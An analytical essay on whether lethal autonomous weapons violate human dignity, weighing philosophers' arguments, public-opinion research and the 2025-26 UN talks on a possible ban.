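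- Machines might come to have emotions, just as aircraft came to fly without flapping their wings.

The helicopter case concerns killing the wrong people, but the dignity argument has to hold when the target is the right one. The point about future machines shows at most that the argument would not apply to a machine with emotions. The objection about soldiers is harder to answer. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO pilots over Kosovo, who dropped bombs from 15,000 feet on targets they never saw. He finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of their minds. A defender of the dignity argument has to say that the capacity to understand matters even when nobody is using it.

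Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, come close to saying that killing by machine adds a wrong that other killing lacks. They are replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023), who denies that autonomous weapons are a new departure from human agency. One of his examples is "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place instead of at particular people. Schwarz and Renic answer that a soldier who doesn't know whom he is shooting at still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one.

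As with Koch's argument, the difficulty is that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon understands this too. Schwarz and Renic distinguish him from the gunner because nobody can know in advance exactly what such a weapon will do, so programming it differs from deciding to kill in the moment. That reason concerns what the officer can foresee more than what the machine understands, so it leads back to Heyns's point about deliberation.

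Schwarz and Renic accept that autonomous violence is not entirely new, and say that it often intensifies older problems. In their earlier *Crimes of Dispassion*, they compare it with historical episodes in which people sorted victims into categories and killed them dispassionately, with responsibility spread across a system.

The change from human to machine killing can be gradual, as when an officer approves targets that a machine proposes. Schwarz and Renic describe targeting systems whose operators have to authorise as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. These are not autonomous weapons, since a human approves every attack, but most of Heyns's complaints apply to them. If what Heyns objects to violates human dignity, the violation can begin before a weapon becomes autonomous.

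How much of the burden such an officer carries is partly a question for psychologists. Saxton similarly argues that there may be more killing if the people who launch autonomous weapons feel further removed from it.

### Mines and hidden switches

A defender can accept that mines wrong soldiers in the same way as autonomous weapons. This does little to weaken the argument, because mines also kill without further human intervention and so don't show that killing under human control involves the same wrong. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, notes that many people already feel uneasy about landmines, and that the comparison might make them more uneasy about mines, not less uneasy about robots. The defender would have to object even to a mine that could kill only enemy soldiers, which goes further than the usual complaint that mines kill civilians.

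Accepting the same about artillery would be much harder. If every gunner who fires at an unseen enemy violates that enemy's dignity, then almost all modern warfare violates dignity, and the argument becomes Sharkey's first answer, that war itself is the violation.

The military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker raises a different difficulty in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can operate either autonomously or by remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, only the person who set the switch may know whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that this does not refute the objection, since a peeping Tom violates privacy even if nobody catches him. He still finds the objection awkward, because the law and ethics of war deal mostly with physical harm.

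The awkwardness doesn't seem very great, because much that matters morally in war is hidden from outsiders. When a bomb hits a school, only the pilot may know whether he aimed at it, and that can be the difference between a crime and an accident.

### Respect between enemies

Haiden's idea that the real dispute is about non-conscious violence against conscious beings suggests another reply. A sophisticated machine might go to great lengths to preserve human life, but it could not appreciate that a person has their own point of view. One objection is that shells and mines aren't conscious either. Haiden answers that people made the decisions when they killed with earlier machines, whereas an autonomous weapon may make a decision that no human foresaw.

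Haiden then asks why that should violate anyone's dignity. The best answer he finds is that the choice of weapon can express disrespect. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. She does her job earnestly, but the newspaper has still shown the pianist some disrespect. But the pianist might also welcome a widely read critic who will help his career. Because such signals are open to interpretation, Haiden concludes that non-conscious violence does not necessarily violate dignity.

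Sparrow gives a fuller account of how killing can express disrespect, starting from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that even in war people must treat each other as subjects and not merely as parts of a situation. Soldiers do this when they ask whether someone is a combatant, because they acknowledge that he might have a right not to be attacked. If a machine makes the choice, this relationship between persons seems to be missing.

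Sparrow sees that this argument, like Koch's, treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only the officer's tool, the relationship is between the officer and the people the weapon kills. It need not matter that the officer doesn't know who they are, since someone who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know either. But Sparrow adds that the more people praise these weapons for making complex decisions alone, the harder it is to think of them as mere tools.

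Sparrow therefore appeals to convention. What counts as mutilating a corpse depends partly on what people at the time regard as disrespectful, yet mutilating an enemy's corpse is still wrong. Similarly, if people widely see sending a robot to kill someone as treating him like vermin, then sending one expresses contempt, even if the officer who sends it has some relationship with the victim. Sparrow concedes that this makes the foundations of the case "weaker than critics have sometimes maintained", though he thinks they are strong enough to support a ban.

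Unlike Heyns's complaints, an appeal to convention can separate the autonomous weapon from the shell even if there is no deep difference between them, because people may see only one as an insult. It matters little if nobody can justify the convention further, since spitting at someone's feet is an insult because people take it as one. But a wrong that depends on convention could disappear if soldiers and civilians got used to autonomous weapons.

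Sparrow also needs evidence that people see the weapons as disrespectful. He cites a public opinion survey that found strong hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, but people might be hostile because they expect the robots to malfunction. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, uses a more suitable measure. It asks whether autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable and whether machines should ever make life-and-death decisions without human control, and its questions don't mention accuracy or civilian casualties. Even this doesn't quite measure what Sparrow needs, because someone can think a weapon is immoral without thinking it disrespects the person it kills.

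## How much the dignity argument should count in deciding on a ban

Suppose an army would kill 500 enemy soldiers in a campaign whether or not it used autonomous weapons, but would kill 100 civilians under human control and 60 with the weapons. These numbers are imaginary, and experts dispute whether real weapons would do so well, but this is the hardest case for the dignity argument. Anyone who supports a ban for the sake of dignity has to explain what it offers the 40 additional civilians who would die under it.

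### Heyns's answer

Heyns challenges his own position by asking whether defenders of human rights are really willing to give up life-saving technology for "vague considerations such as dignity". He accepts that very large numbers of lives may be at stake. The dilemma doesn't arise for accurate weapons under meaningful human control, which he thinks armies may even have a duty to use.

Heyns replies that humans and machines both make mistakes, so the choice requires weighing all the harms and benefits, including what the weapons do to our idea of a dignified life. He adds that societies do not always take the safest option. Human rights law forbids torture even where it would save lives, and limits mass surveillance even where it would expose terrorist plots. Finally, he argues that the conflict is not simply between civilians' lives and soldiers' dignity, because autonomous weapons also threaten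 civilians and the dignity of the people in whose name they kill. Machines will still make errors, and perhaps nobody will be held responsible for them.

The comparison with torture is weaker than it looks. In the usual example, an interrogator who refuses to torture a prisoner fails to stop a bomb that somebody else planted. An army that refuses to use autonomous weapons kills the extra 40 civilians itself. Many people who always reject torture rely on this difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, and here it counts against refusing to use the weapons. Heyns could answer that the army doesn't have to attack. But if the campaign is lawful and will go ahead anyway, a ban means 100 dead civilians instead of 60.

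Heyns has a better reply earlier in the article, where he separates the judgment of a single attack from the choice of a general rule. An anti-personnel landmine might be lawful and useful in some situations, yet the risk of abuse is high enough to justify banning all of them. Similarly, states could ban autonomous weapons while admitting that the ban will sometimes lead to more deaths. This reply depends on a forecast that the weapons would do enough harm elsewhere to justify the ban, so dignity doesn't have to outweigh the 40 deaths in the imagined campaign. Critics can dispute that forecast with evidence.

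### Kahn's case for sometimes requiring the weapons

The philosopher Leonard Kahn thinks that dignity itself can count in favor of the 40. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, he uses "Prohibitionists" for people who argue that using the weapons without meaningful human control violates dignity and should therefore be illegal. He objects that their central concept is contested and hard to apply, and that they have not agreed on any feature that is common to all autonomous weapons, unique to them, and always in conflict with dignity. He adds that an absolute ban seems implausible if the weapons could sometimes serve a good cause.

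Kahn treats dignity as a high moral status that rests at least partly on personal autonomy, the capacity to govern one's life by one's own values. Civilians have used that capacity to stay out of the fighting, which leaves them nearly defenceless. Soldiers who attack them anyway treat them as beings who could not have made such a choice. Kahn therefore agrees with the Prohibitionists that a weapon that can't tell civilians from combatants violates dignity. (The reasoning fits adults better than infants, who have chosen nothing.)

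He then describes three cases, all set in a just war and all involving weapons far better than those of 2022:

- An officer has to capture a position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, while the machines would distinguish accurately. Kahn thinks the officer may use the machines.
- Capturing the position would also prevent the enemy from committing large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. Now Kahn thinks the officer must use the machines.
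- A second company is available, and its soldiers would probably behave well, but the machines would distinguish even more reliably. Kahn thinks the officer must still use the machines unless some other reason counts against it.

The last case takes the argument furthest because it involves no bad soldiers. It depends on a principle Kahn adds to the ordinary rule of distinction. If one way of reaching a legitimate objective is more likely than the others to spare civilians, that is a reason to choose it, though other reasons may override it.

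A Prohibitionist will reply that using the machines still shows contempt for the enemy soldiers they kill. Kahn grants this for the sake of argument and divides dignity into two levels. Violations of basic dignity, such as torture and enslavement, seriously damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life. Violations of non-basic dignity, such as some forms of bigotry, are wrong but do less damage. Kahn argues that preventing basic violations takes priority, almost regardless of how much non-basic violation this involves. Failing to protect civilians falls in the basic category, and expressing contempt for combatants falls in the non-basic one because the contempt doesn't stop anyone from living as they choose.

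Most of the argument depends on that classification, for which Kahn offers what he calls a "promissory note". He defines basic violations by the damage they do, so a wrong that consists only in an attitude can never be basic, however grave it is. Heyns would reject this definition because he considers treating a person as an object the central offence against dignity.

Kahn's own position, which he calls "Weak Restrictionism", permits autonomous weapons only if they do what a responsible soldier would do: attack out of military necessity, distinguish combatants from civilians, never target civilians, and minimise incidental harm to them. In July 2022, he knew of few if any situations in which machines could be expected to outperform well-trained, conscientious soldiers. He still concludes that dignity requires further research into the weapons, whereas on the Prohibitionist view it requires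 the research to stop.

His cases weaken the moral claim behind the proposed treaty more than the proposal itself. If he is right, they show that particular uses would be permissible or even obligatory. A government could agree and still sign a ban because, to use the reason Heyns gives about landmines, it doesn't trust everyone who would own the weapons to use them as Kahn's officer does.

### An absolute bar or one weight among others

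If dignity is an absolute bar, the army may not use the machines whether they would spare 40 civilians or 40,000. This view is consistent, and many people hold it about torture, but it has an uncomfortable result here. The same number of enemy soldiers die either way, so the ban exposes civilians to a higher risk of death to spare those soldiers an indignity. A civilian who didn't know whether she would be among the dead would have good reason to prefer the machines.

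If dignity is one consideration to be weighed against others, its defenders have to say roughly how much it counts. On Heyns's account, the machines in the imagined campaign wrong all 560 people they kill, civilians included. Suppose that each of these wrongs is some fraction as bad as a civilian's death. Since the machines spare 40 civilians, the ban is better on balance only if that fraction is more than 40/560, or one fourteenth. That isn't obviously too high. If the machines spared only four civilians, the fraction would have to be more than one 140th. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can add up wrongs in this way, but anyone who weighs dignity against other considerations has to make some such comparison, even if only by intuition.

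Autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent, and that could affect the decision on a ban more than dignity does. Heyns fears that people will work less hard to prevent war once machines do the killing. Even if the weapons cut civilian deaths from 100 to 60 per war, total civilian deaths would rise if wars became more than two-thirds more frequent, and nobody knows whether they would.

Heyns moves between two views of dignity. When he calls for a judgment about all the costs and benefits, he treats dignity as one consideration to be weighed against others, but his comparison with torture treats it as grounds for an absolute ban. The absolute view fits his conclusion better, since he wants to forbid fully autonomous weapons even when they surpass human soldiers. It is easier to defend weighing dignity against other considerations, but that commits him to changing his mind if the machines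 turn out to save enough lives.

### Which argument campaigners should put first

Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, want campaigners to lead with dignity partly because that argument doesn't depend on how well the weapons work. Their 2019 paper, *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, traces the usual emphasis on civilians to the treaties against anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which campaigners won by presenting those weapons as indiscriminate. But autonomous weapons, unlike landmines, might one day learn to recognise civilians. Rosert and Sauer thought this unlikely but not impossible, and warned that the argument from distinction has a "possible expiration date". That argument also invites compromises, such as allowing the weapons on the high seas or in zones where few civilians are likely to be.

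Defenders of the dignity argument answer the complaint that dignity is too vague by pointing out that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, including proportionality and unnecessary suffering. The comparison is only partly fair. Lawyers disagree about which attacks are proportionate, but they agree that proportionality compares civilian harm with military gain. The parties to the dignity debate don't agree on what they should be assessing.

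Sharkey prefers to combine several arguments, with most weight on the machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer underrate one advantage of this approach, which is that it may persuade a government that is unmoved by appeals to dignity but worries about civilian deaths. The dignity argument does not depend on how well the weapons perform, so better technology cannot weaken it, but evidence of battlefield failures cannot strengthen it either, and it persuades only those who already share its moral premise. Rosert and Sauer would not object to using both arguments, since they favour "whatever valid argument there is" and disagree with Sharkey mainly about the order.

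Kahn's paper reports two versions of Sharkey's premise. A 2012 article by the roboticist Noel Sharkey held that the weapons lacked sensors and vision systems good enough to separate combatants from civilians or to recognise the wounded. Amanda Sharkey's 2019 paper adds that they lack the wider awareness of a situation that the task requires. AI has since become much better at recognising objects and interpreting scenes, so the point about vision is now much weaker. The point about awareness has held up better. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender, and the difference can depend on local customs or on what he did an hour ago. Modern AI can reason about such things when it has the information, but a weapon overhead often won't have it. Soldiers often don't either, so the relevant test is the one Heyns proposed, which compares machines and humans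 in the same situations.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, still accepts a version of the premise. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which the weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. This judgment about risk covers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. Experience with the weapons is limited. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies have used drones that strike independently in a few conflicts but have not yet deployed them widely.

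### What public opinion can show

Rosert and Sauer also expect the dignity argument to win more public support, because they think most people's reaction to the weapons is visceral rather than legal. They cite a 2013 poll in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed the weapons and a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. Like the survey Sparrow cites, these polls may partly reflect fear of malfunction.

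An experiment can separate that fear from other objections by varying how accurate the machine is. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka surveyed a large sample of Americans and found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons were more error-prone than human-operated ones. They found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. This is a problem for Rosert and Sauer's strategy, because if much of the opposition comes from fear of error, it will weaken as the weapons become more accurate, just as the argument from distinction will.

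Public opinion could matter legally through the Martens Clause, which refers to the "dictates of public conscience". If people in many countries opposed even accurate autonomous weapons, and still did after hearing the arguments on both sides, lawyers could cite this as evidence of those dictates. They would still have to argue about whether public conscience means majority opinion, and whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only guide states in making new law. Rosert and Sauer would rather not rest their case on the clause, because it is controversial and would draw campaigners back into the legal disputes they hope to avoid.

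No survey could prove that the weapons violate dignity. People might oppose them for another reason, such as distrust of the companies that make them. And if dignity belongs to every person regardless of what others think, a majority can be wrong about what violates it, as majorities once were about slavery. Public opinion would matter more directly if, as Sparrow argues, the insult depends on convention.

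### Dignity in the Geneva talks

Diplomats have made little use of the word "dignity". Rosert and Sauer noted that none of the ten guiding principles proposed in the Geneva talks in 2018 referred to dignity. The word is also absent from GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 draft of a possible agreement by the group of government experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft mainly prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the existing law of war, so it would let armies use an accurate one that Heyns would forbid.

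Two passages come closer to his concerns. One restates the Martens Clause, which protects combatants as well as civilians. The other is a request that states ensure "due regard for ethical considerations" when people operate the weapons. Another provision would have restricted the weapons to "military objects", which, read literally, excludes attacks on people, but its stated purpose was to reduce harm to civilians.

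The ICRC complained in August 2026 that a later draft had dropped the restriction on targets. Like Human Rights Watch, it wants any treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but it argues for this without mentioning dignity. It cites the risk of unlawful attacks, and also argues that police forces might use the weapons and that governments, armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them for worse purposes. The paper refers to "ethical concerns" only in general terms. Greater accuracy would weaken the argument about unlawful attacks but not the one about misuse, so dignity isn't the only argument for a ban that could survive it.

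Human Rights Watch mentions dignity briefly. Its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (January 2026) gives algorithmic bias and the loss of human dignity as examples of the risks that justify a ban on systems that target people. By September, its representative Bonnie Docherty was urging states to adopt the draft and leave that ban to later negotiations, as recorded in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

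The experts adopted their report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). *Killer Robots* (2026), an episode of the podcast The Overlap, claims that the United States and Russia had the word "ethics" deleted from the text. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regretted that the final version did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

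More than 70 states backed the draft as a basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026), and on 29 October 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision.

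Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text shrank during the final night of the Review Conference in November. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By his account, most states began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At around two in the morning, they were offering only to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The conference finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with a target date of 2028, but did not decide whether it will be binding. Dignity does not figure in Løvold's account of the dispute.

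Rosert and Sauer conceded in 2019 that dignity carries little weight in talks under a convention devoted to the law of war. They expected the issue to move elsewhere, as landmines and cluster munitions had when that convention failed to act on them. Løvold now thinks that states serious about binding rules will have to leave. Outside the convention, they would not need Russia or the United States to agree to a ban on weapons that target people, and they could give dignity as a reason for it, but the ban would bind only the states that joined it.
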